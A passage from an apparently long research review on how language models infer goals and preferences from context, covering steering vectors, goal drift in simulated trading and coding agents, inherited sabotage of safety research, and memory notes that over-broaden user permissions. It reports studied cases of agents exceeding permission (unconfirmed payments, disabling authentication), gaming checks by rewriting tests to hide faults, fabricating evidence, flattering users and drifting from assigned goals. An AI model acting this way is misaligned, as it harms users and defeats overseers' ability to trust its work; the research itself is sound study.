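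As Bigelow and colleagues found, a steering vector shifts the log odds by a constant as long as it stays in place, which is consistent with the idea that steering changes a prior. Li and colleagues also added a vector only once, at the end of a record, and then showed the model 16 new flips. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record. An equally long passage about a library did not remove the vector's effect, so the new flips must have. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the vector's effect lasted about as well as a real record's. A changed prior would not need renewing, so in at least some models steering is better described as continuous pressure on the answer.

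*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because it shows that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the internal state that examples produce. The researchers steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate from English into Spanish. The steering vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical change that examples produced in the activations at the same layer. Vectors the size of that typical change had little effect. The method differed from Bigelow and colleagues', and the researchers tested only these two cases.

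### Which persona did the model infer?

Bigelow and colleagues chose to include only two hypotheses in the belief equation, the persona and its opposite, but a language model may be choosing among many more. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings moved along smooth paths in a space where related emotions lay close together, and steering towards one emotion shifted the whole path. The researchers found it harder to write an equation for how evidence accumulates in a story, because sentences differ so much in what they reveal. The persona curves are probably tidy partly because the prompts consist of very similar examples.

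In a richer space, steering can also change more than its user intends. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) had models infer a distribution from a list of numbers and found that standard linear steering could also shift features of that distribution other than the one being steered. Methods that followed the curved arrangement of the model's activations caused less of this unintended change.

The persona prompts are underspecified. Demonstrations made up of answers that a chat model would normally reject fit both the narcissist and a contrarian who always says the opposite of what the assistant would say. The test questions come from the same set of statements, so they may not distinguish the two. Yan and colleagues found that 128 statements from one persona raised that persona's weight in Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one third to 0.95, but the alternatives were two other personas, not a contrarian.

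A better test would include questions that the narcissist and the ordinary assistant would answer the same way but the contrarian would get wrong, such as whether Paris is in France. A novelist who pastes in a character's answers presumably wants a narcissist who still knows where Paris is, and a high rate of matching answers on the original questions doesn't show that the model has inferred that persona.

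## Trading agents that take over the goal shown in their history

In the persona experiments, researchers wrote the assistant's earlier answers. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over many steps, writes much of its own prompt, because its actions stay in its context. After a hundred steps, the context holds one statement of the goal and a hundred examples of the agent's behaviour, which may not match that goal. Goal drift happens when an agent departs from the goal it was given over a long context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund.

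### A fund with two incompatible goals

The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) makes the agent a portfolio manager and tells it either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and growth forecasts for a handful of stocks. It uses tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. In a typical quarter, the heavy emitters grow by 8–11% and the low emitters by less than 2%, so no portfolio can both maximise profits and minimise emissions.

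Arike and colleagues made the goal harder to keep in two ways. In the pressure test, which lasted 30 quarters, the agent received news articles and emails arguing for the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint that low returns were hurting retirees. The messages never told the agent to change its goal, but if it began to drift, it received more articles praising the new direction. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

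In the goal-switching test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. The agent had to check the fund's size itself. The researchers fixed the length of the profit phase in advance, at 2 to 64 quarters, and scored the agent on the ten quarters that followed. Some runs also included pressure.

The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no interim goal:

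drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of available money the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal. Suppose an agent has $100 million to invest over a whole run. If it puts $80 million into such stocks in the baseline and $60 million under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score measures inaction in the goal-switching test. If heavy emitters still make up 45% of the portfolio at the end, compared with 5% in the baseline, the inaction score is 0.40.

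### Four models from 2024

All four models drifted under a system prompt that only stated the goal. Agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether agents drifted more from profit because the models preferred low emissions or because the messages favouring low emissions were more persuasive.

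A stronger prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal completely. This significantly reduced drift for every model and goal, nearly eliminating it. But the baseline runs all used the stronger prompt, so a high drift score under the weaker prompt may partly reflect a looser reading of "maximize the profits". A manager given only that instruction could reasonably give some weight to what investors wanted.

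Most models drifted in the goal-switching test, even though it used the stronger prompt throughout. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, some of which exceeded 100,000 tokens. It drifted only slightly, through inaction, under the hardest conditions. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

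At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following, and the answers largely matched the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right goal, while GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of goals after goal switching with pressure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku recalled both phases of its instructions correctly, then said it had abandoned the environmental limits and was now maximising returns.

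### Distance from the instruction or exposure to earlier behaviour

A long profit phase moves the system prompt further back in the context and adds examples of profit-seeking. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with other material.

| Change to the context | What the agent still has | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| One token, repeated to the same length | The distance, but no examples | Much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction |
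| Random strings in place of the agent's replies and tool use | Examples of meaningless replies | Rises with the number of examples |
| Everything removed except the system prompt | The portfolio, but no history | No clear rise with a longer profit phase |
| Another model's profit phase | Examples from a different agent | GPT-4o mini drifts less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifts more after GPT-4o mini's |

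Therefore, neither distance alone nor the complexity of the inherited portfolio explains much of the drift. The random strings suggest that agents imitate their history. An agent that copies the strings can't call its tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score. It also can't be inferring the fund's goal from them, because the strings don't express any goal.

The same imitation may also have caused the original drift, but this is less certain. For each model, Arike and colleagues correlated the drift after random strings with the drift after a real profit phase. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. Each used only five phase lengths, so it had to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and most did not. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive". Most of the differences in the swapped-history test were not significant either.

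### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, developed the swapped-history test into their main experiment and used newer models. They scored the state of the fund in each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

A fund with $80 million in suitable stocks and $20 million in unsuitable ones scores 0.2, and a fund that holds only cash scores 0.5. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it has no baseline and can return to zero as soon as an agent corrects its portfolio.

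GPT-4o-mini drifted from its profit goal under 30 quarters of pressure towards low emissions, but the newer models showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model a 30-quarter history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and asked it to manage the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All the models started from the same history, so some of these differences could be specific to it.

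In the goal-switching test, agents first had to minimise emissions and then maximise profits, the reverse of the order Arike and colleagues had used. When the newer models ran the test from the start, they recognised when to switch, although Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably afterwards. In the inherited version, GPT-4o-mini managed the first phase and the next ten quarters before another model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a score of zero, and when it lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did.

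A third test used each model's own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually noticed the change, and in one case wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

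Menon and colleagues suspected that models might resist drift simply because they rank the system prompt above other text. To test this, they stated the profit goal in the system prompt, then asked for low emissions in a user message.

| Model | Consistently recovers from the inherited 30-quarter drift | Consistently recovers after the inherited 32-quarter first phase | Adopts the reversed goal after its own history | Follows the system prompt over the user |
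|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes | Always |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | Third most often |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | Usually | More often than without reasoning |

Following the system prompt is weakly linked to resisting drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead, but adapted easily when the system prompt changed. Handling a direct contradiction between two instructions may be a different problem from handling a history that conflicts with one instruction.

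Inherited drift was also weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pressured it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient was placed first. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so placing only one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones gives a score of 2/4, or 0.5.

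After inheriting a history of drift under pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. After an inherited goal switch, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash fell short. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain why the results differ between the two tasks. "Drift" here means only departure from the assigned goal, and many people would prefer an agent that put the sickest patients first even if that was not its assigned goal.

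### Later tests with other kinds of history

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. An agent completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while the code contained comments in favour of the other value. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini, which had been among the most robust models in the trading experiments, broke it in favour of security more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. It resisted pressure towards speed when the rule favoured security. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted from usefulness towards privacy but hardly at all in the other direction. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

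Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models a short record of three harmful actions and a choice of four next steps, two of them safe. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step in 100 scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the researcher reordered the options. When the instructions also asked the models to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, most of the larger models usually chose a harmful step. The same request had little effect when the record was harmless. Each test involved a single choice, with the models' reasoning switched off where possible.

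*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, used longer and more realistic histories. In its tests, one model began to sabotage a research task, and another model then received its reasoning and actions. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four started sabotage unprompted. But the models could reliably distinguish these tests from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use. AISI considers such handovers plausible wherever several models work on the same research.

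Newer models are not always more resistant. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefills, which are passages written by someone else and presented as the model's own earlier output.

### Evidence, habit or an unclear instruction

A new manager who finds thirty quarters of green investments might conclude that the owners want them, even if the written mandate says to pursue profit. Suppose the mandate (for a trading agent, the system prompt) makes profit 1,000 times as probable as low emissions, and each green quarter without an objection from management is 1.3 times as likely if the owners really want low emissions. Thirty such quarters favour low emissions by about 2,600 to 1, which raises the probability of that goal to 0.72. If the manager knows that the previous one was unreliable, each quarter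 might favour low emissions by only 1.05 to 1, and the probability stays below 0.01.

Some of the results fit this account. After taking over, Qwen3-235B described renewable energy as part of "our commitment to sustainability", as if the history had defined the fund's purpose. Kirk and colleagues found that models rarely recognised that the inherited history was not their own, so they may have had little reason to discount it. Rodríguez Salgado's results also show that models can infer a goal from a record when their instructions make the record relevant.

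But drift does not seem to be only a mistake about what the owners want, because a model can state the right goal and still not act on it. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B stated that profit was its sole objective and called two green stocks "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. Other models invested new money for profit but left old green holdings in place. A mistake about the goal could still explain these cases if the goal a model states is not the one that guides its actions, just as GPT-3.5-turbo did not always use the medical priors it stated. But that explanation is hard to test because it relies on a hidden belief at odds with everything the model says.

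Habit explains this gap more easily. A model can describe its instructions correctly while its actions continue a routine from the context, and the random-string test shows that models can copy a routine that has no purpose. But the models that bought the right stocks and kept the wrong ones broke only one part of the routine, which habit alone doesn't predict. Habit also can't explain how drift begins. In the coding tests, agents set a pattern of obeying the rule early on, but violations still increased.

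An unclear instruction caused part of the problem. The original prompt told agents to use 100% of their "quarterly budget", which could be read as only new money. When Menon and colleagues added that existing investments counted too, GPT-5-mini's recovery after inheriting a drifted history went from imperfect to consistent. The change made little or no difference for most other models. Arike and colleagues' goal-switching prompt had explicitly told agents to sell high-emission stocks, and many still failed to.

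The models' own preferences complicate all three explanations. In the trading tests with a history from GPT-4o-mini, models that inherited drift always drifted towards low emissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted that goal from the inherited history, the user's message and the edited system prompt. A preference for low emissions could explain all three results, although the model did switch to profit when it had managed the first phase itself. The emergency-room results suggest that such preferences are not decisive, since most models there returned to a goal that many people would find objectionable.

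The evidence best supports the view that pressure and existing preferences start the drift, and the resulting history then helps sustain it. When a model adopts the old goal outright, as Qwen3-235B did after some takeovers, its inference about what the owners want probably contributes. Outright adoption also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization better than a partial switch does, because an agent that buys for profit but keeps its green stocks pursues neither goal competently.

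A further experiment could attach one of two notes to the same inherited history, saying either that the owners had approved the previous manager's investments or that they had dismissed the manager for ignoring the mandate. A model that treats the history as evidence of what the owners want should behave very differently in the two cases, while one that just continues the pattern should hardly change. Repeating the test with a history that drifted towards profit would show how much the results depend on the model's own preferences.

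## Assistants that turn one-off requests into standing rules

The trading agents departed from their goals within one long context. Persistent memory extends the problem across sessions, because an agent saves notes or transcripts and later sessions start with them in the prompt. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of harmless work can lead to harmful behaviour. In each experiment, a model first completed a task for a scripted user. The researchers then gave the model a different task in a new session, along with either its own note or the raw transcript from the first, and compared its behaviour with that of the same model without memory.

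The later tasks were chosen so that the right behaviour did not depend on the memory, so any rise in harmful actions came from applying the memory too widely. Most of the results are for five Claude models, and a supplement covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### A broad note or a broad reading

The paper compares three sets of situations. For a history H and a memory m:

- sc(H) contains the situations in which the user's request really applies;
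- sc(m) contains those that the memory covers as written;
- sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent π acts on the memory.

Write-time overgeneralization occurs when sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). If the agent then acts on the memory in a situation x outside sc(H), the error has one of two sources:

x ∈ sc(m): the agent follows a note that is too broad

x ∉ sc(m): the agent applies the memory beyond its stated scope (read-time overgeneralization)

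Suppose the shop owner tells an assistant "no need to ask me" while it deletes old newsletters. The assistant could record this as "no questions when deleting old newsletters", which keeps the scope of the request, or as "no questions", which drops it. An agent that followed the first note literally would make no mistakes. With the second, it would never ask, so its error rate would equal the share of later tasks that require a question. If an agent had the first note and still issued a 5,000-euro refund without asking, that would be a reading error. A raw transcript leaves nothing out, so Liang and colleagues count every error an agent makes with one as a reading error.

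### Permission to skip a question

In the autonomy experiments, agents carried out 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting a TODO file or revoking an unused development token. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

The later tasks were simulated but had higher stakes than the chores. On a ten-point scale of stakes, a model judge gave them a median of 9, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to consult the user before acting. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The system prompt also told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions.

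Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs without memory. When they had their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. After one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notes that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It then sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs with this note in its prompt, and in none without it.

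The table gives the share of unsafe actions in the 200 scenarios where the agent could ask the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The notes came only from coding chores, but they increased unsafe actions in everyday tasks about as much as in coding tasks. In one everyday task, Sonnet 4.6 cancelled a patient's care visit without mentioning that her son, who would be there instead, had not been trained to give her eye drops.

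Much of the harm began when the assistants wrote their notes. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's request, by two levels on average. But a note's stated scope did not reliably predict the harm it caused. Notes at the lower levels led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

The transcripts show reading errors directly. They had a much smaller effect than notes when the agent had a single action to take. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely in about 83% of runs with either transcripts or notes as memory. Liang and colleagues do not know why batches make such a difference.

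### Speed as a lasting goal

In a variation, the user never mentioned confirmation but added "you should prioritize speed here" to the request for a chore. For each Claude model, a model judge classified 77–99% of the notes as recording a lasting goal. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to the task where the user stated it.

These notes raised the rate of unsafe actions to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7. After deleting a helper script for a user in a hurry, Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notes that the user "prefers fast execution over extra confirmation steps". Later, when asked to fix an unreliable login system, it switched on a setting that lets people in without authentication whenever the identity service times out. It never opened the configuration that would have shown what the setting did.

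Speed notes usually did less harm than permission notes. The exception was Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks with an optional check, where speed notes led to unsafe actions in 72% of runs, compared with 66% for permission notes. A user who always wants speed has given a reason to skip such a check, but a user who dislikes interruptions has not, because the check interrupts nobody.

This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization well. The agent can do what the user wants, since it does so without the note, but with the note it competently pursues speed instead. The calculator made the opposite mistake by asking questions when there was nothing to find out.

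GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% of theirs, and 22% of its speed notes kept the priority tied to the task. Its speed notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions in all four groups of scenarios, from 15% to 31% in one and from 7% to 29% in another. Transcripts of the same sessions had almost no effect.

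### Requests for kindness or rigour

The feedback experiments began with a user in distress. Some users had failed an exam or lost a pet, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism would hurt. Others had suffered because somebody had not corrected their errors, and were tired of reassurance. Each model wrote ten notes for each kind of user. In new sessions, it judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written.

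| Note | Later judgement | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Endorses a wrong solution | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 53% | 84% |
| Rigour | Finds a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | 1% | 60% |
| Rigour | Prefers the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

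The notes shifted judgements of poems more than judgements of mathematics. We would expect this if a note acts like a prior, because a wrong answer is strong evidence against a solution, while the quality of a poem is more debatable. But Opus 4.7 sometimes accepted a wrong mathematical answer despite the evidence. One solution gave the chance of drawing two face cards from a pack as 12/221. The model correctly calculated 66/1326, which is 11/221, and then confirmed the user's answer. It missed this error with nine of the ten kindness notes and in two of ten runs without memory.

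Rigour notes also lowered the grades that all five Claude models gave to strong olympiad proofs. The drop was at most about a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale, much smaller than the drop for arguments.

A user who complains about lenient feedback presumably wants strict feedback on other work too, so it was reasonable for Sonnet 4.6 to carry the preference over. But it misjudged what the user hoped to gain, which was to hear about real errors. It wrote a rule to "prioritize finding what's wrong over acknowledging what's right", which an agent can follow even when nothing is wrong, by inventing errors that don't help the user. About 92% of rigour notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of kindness notes.

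### Repairs that hide a fault

In the third setting, agents repaired outdated tests. Each of 20 small functions came from an outside project. The project's developers had deliberately changed how the function behaved, but the local test still checked for the old behaviour. The agent could not edit the function, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent kept a running note over ten such sessions.

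Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. This time the test was correct and the locked function was a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault. The researchers counted how often it instead "masked" the fault by changing the test so that it no longer failed.

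They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The last two columns show how many percentage points the notes added to the cheating rate. The first of the two counts runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest, and the second excludes them.

| Model | Masked, no memory | Masked, transcript | Masked, own note | Added cheating, all runs | Added cheating, finished runs |
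|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | 19 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | 45 | 35 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1 | 12 |

Most masked tests kept the same input but changed the expected output to the faulty one. In the permission case, 30 of the 33 masked tests required that an unknown role be able to delete things. Such a test would fail if a developer later fixed the function.

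Liang and colleagues conclude that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. This is true when all runs are counted, with Opus 4.8's cheating rate rising from 29% to 74%, but memory also changed how many runs finished. Among finished runs, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88% even without memory, so its rate could rise only slightly, while Fable 5, which had appeared unaffected by memory, was affected. The ranking of models therefore depends partly on how unfinished runs are counted. Fable 5's low masking rate also depends on how ended sessions are counted, because its safety classifier ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes. Excluding the ended sessions raises the rate from 5% to 9%.

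### How far one request should reach

These experiments resemble few-example inference, where the agent has to infer how broadly a user's preference applies. A user who lets the agent make one deletion without confirmation might want no questions about routine clean-ups, or no questions about anything. The request fits both, so the scope the agent infers depends on its prior.

Several results fit a prior that favors broad rules. Most models wrote a standing rule after a single session, and both Sonnet models masked more than half of the faults after one test repair. The experiment also encouraged broad rules. The prompt asked for a note that would help the user in future sessions, which a note about a finished deletion would not do. The later session then presented the note as something loaded every time. An agent could reasonably take both as evidence that the preference was meant to last,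 but not that it covered million-dollar payments.

Repeated examples should have narrowed the rule. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, explain why. If n examples come at random from the set of things a rule h covers, their probability is

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

where |h| is the size of the set. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two. The numbers 2, 16 and 4 fit both rules, but they are (50/7)³, or about 364, times as probable under the narrower one.

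By the same reasoning, if half of all failing tests are outdated, ten random examples of the rule "update any failing test" would all involve outdated tests only once in 1,024 times, whereas examples of "update outdated tests" always would. The narrow rule loses this advantage if the examples are not a random sample, for instance because one software release made ten tests outdated at once. Even then, more repairs should not favour the broad rule over the narrow one. Yet Sonnet 4.6 masked 52% of faults after one session and 99% after fifteen. Other models did not show such a steady rise, and each figure is based on only six notes.

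When Padmanabhan and colleagues simply asked five older models, including GPT-4o, whether another number or city belonged with the examples, they found little sign of this narrowing. It appeared when the prompt listed the properties of each item. Models may be able to weigh a narrow rule against a broad one but fail to consider the narrow one unprompted. An agent that writes a note straight after a chore might also fail to consider the narrow rule.

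Other results do not look like inference from a prior. The word "here" in "prioritize speed here" is evidence about the request's scope, but it was nearly always missing from the notes. A prior for broad rules should also affect how models read transcripts, but Sonnet 5 masked 82% of faults when given notes and 1% when given transcripts of the same sessions. Models seem to treat the notes partly as instructions. In one ImpossibleBench run, Opus 4.8 first observed that the task was "not the small repo pattern in my memory notes". After a failed submission, it decided that the task matched the pattern exactly and edited the test.

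Even a firm belief in the broad rule would not justify the worst actions. If a wrong payment is 1,000 times as bad for the user as an interruption, the agent should skip the question only when the chance of a wrong payment is below one in 1,000. An unverified account raises that chance far above the threshold, and very few users who dislike questions would want the agent to send the money anyway.

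### The right preference on the wrong occasion

Studies of personalization find similar errors when researchers supply the memories themselves. Models in *BenchPreS* (2026) put emojis into financial advice and formatted a legal dispute as a school newsletter because the user liked those styles in other contexts. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes models that apply one person's preference to other people or to a shared decision.

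*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of the situation by using 1,227 pairs of cases that differed only in the user's circumstances, not in the user's preference or request. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has enough credit for hand-poured coffee in one version but only enough for the self-service urn in the other. Eight recent models first chose among four prepared replies and later wrote their own.

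When choosing from prepared replies, seven of the eight models chose well in both situations in 54–66% of pairs. When writing their own answers, all eight did well in both situations in only 4–18% of the pairs that could be scored, and they applied the preference in both situations in 71–92%. In one example, the user had too little credit for hand-poured coffee. Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary coffee when given a list of replies, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn coffee and find another shop later.

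Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) offer an explanation in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. They took preferences from *BenchPreS* and from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), and asked models either to decide which ones applied or to answer the user. Google's Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable *BenchPreS* preferences when it only had to decide, but its answers scored 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those same preferences.

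To find out what had changed, the researchers measured a decision score for each preference:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

They compared prompts that asked only for decisions with prompts that also mentioned that an answer would follow. Mentioning the answer raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.3 to 5.2, although the model had not yet written any of it. Mentioning a fixed closing sentence instead had little effect or lowered the score. The models' ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones hardly changed.

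For Qwen3.5-27B on *BenchPreS*, the shift was about 1.26. The model would have a 27% chance of applying a preference with a score of −1 when it only decides whether to apply it, and a 56% chance when it also has to answer. Having to answer adds a constant to the log odds, as activation steering does in the persona experiments. The model still has the evidence about the situation, but needs more of it to leave a preference out.

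### Preferences that should have carried over

Models are also bad at extending preferences to new situations, so their errors aren't simply a matter of applying preferences too readily. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, created 100 fictional users with long chat histories. Some test questions concerned preferences a user had revealed, and others concerned preferences that a reader could infer from the reason behind the revealed ones. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on the preferences that had to be inferred.

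*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses real conversations from two people to test how well models follow preferences about how to work. One user had corrected a product analysis for focusing on market share instead of who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product without repeating the correction. On a scale from 0 to 2, three models averaged between 0.47 and 0.79 without the earlier conversation and between 0.59 and 1.15 with it. The preference carried over only in part, even though the researchers had selected the relevant conversation for the model.

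The earlier conversation also raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence from 5.8% to 10.1%. In some cases, the user had asked for specific evidence and the new material contained none, so the model made some up. Like the rigour notes, the invented evidence follows the form of the user's preference but defeats its purpose.

Both errors can occur in one model. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations in 81% of Lu and colleagues' pairs, and was among the models that extended preferences poorly in Guo and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that models give too much weight to whether a preference and a request share a topic, and too little to whether the user's reason applies. Suppose a user buys cruelty-free cosmetics out of concern for animals, and the model applies that preference to any request that scores above 1.5 points, where a matching topic adds 2 points and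 a matching reason adds 1. The model would apply the preference to a cosmetics request that has nothing to do with animal welfare, but not to a request on another topic where animal welfare matters.

| Request | Same topic | Same reason | Points | Model applies the preference | User wants it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo for the user | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Perfume for a colleague who has named a brand | Yes | No | 2 | Yes | No |
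| Washing powder for the user | No | Yes | 1 | No | Yes |

No threshold gets all three right. Raising it to 2.5 corrects the perfume but not the washing powder, and lowering it to 0.5 does the opposite. Giving the reason 2 points and the topic 1 corrects both.

Several studies support this account. Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request. In 99.4% of pairs, it marked the preference for use in both situations, so the topic alone could not distinguish the two situations. In *PACIFIC* (2026), preferences from other areas of life helped models answer a question when those preferences reflected the same personality trait, but could distract the models otherwise.

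Prompts that made models more cautious acted like a higher threshold for applying a preference. In Lu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a stricter instruction reduced unsuitable uses of a preference, but it also reduced suitable uses in seven of eight models. In Yang and Liu's test, telling models to apply a preference "only when relevant" lowered all three models' scores, although the preference was relevant in every case. Guo and colleagues tried the opposite, reminding models to consider past preferences. This improved the models' performance on inferred preferences, but the study did not test whether it also increased unsuitable uses.

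Liang and colleagues' notes were easily applied across topics, which seems to contradict this account, but a note like "no confirmation before taking actions" no longer names a topic, so it matches every action. It also omits the reason for the preference, so an agent can't tell where the preference should stop or where else it should apply. If the shop owner wanted no questions because small refunds are not worth the time, the same reason covers small exchanges but not a 5,000-euro refund. An agent following "no questions about refunds" would ask about the small exchanges and issue the large refund without asking.

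### Keeping a memory within its limits

Liang and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. Developers could train models to record who gave a permission, and for which task and occasion. The software around a model could store each memory with its scope and ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Models could also learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high.

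They filled the memory file with harmless facts about the user, such as an interest in gardening, before the agent wrote its note, which was the closest they came to testing a remedy. A profile of about 1,200 characters changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points. A longer one reduced Sonnet 4.6's average from 80% to 53% because fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. The notes that did state one were as harmful as before. Three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement.

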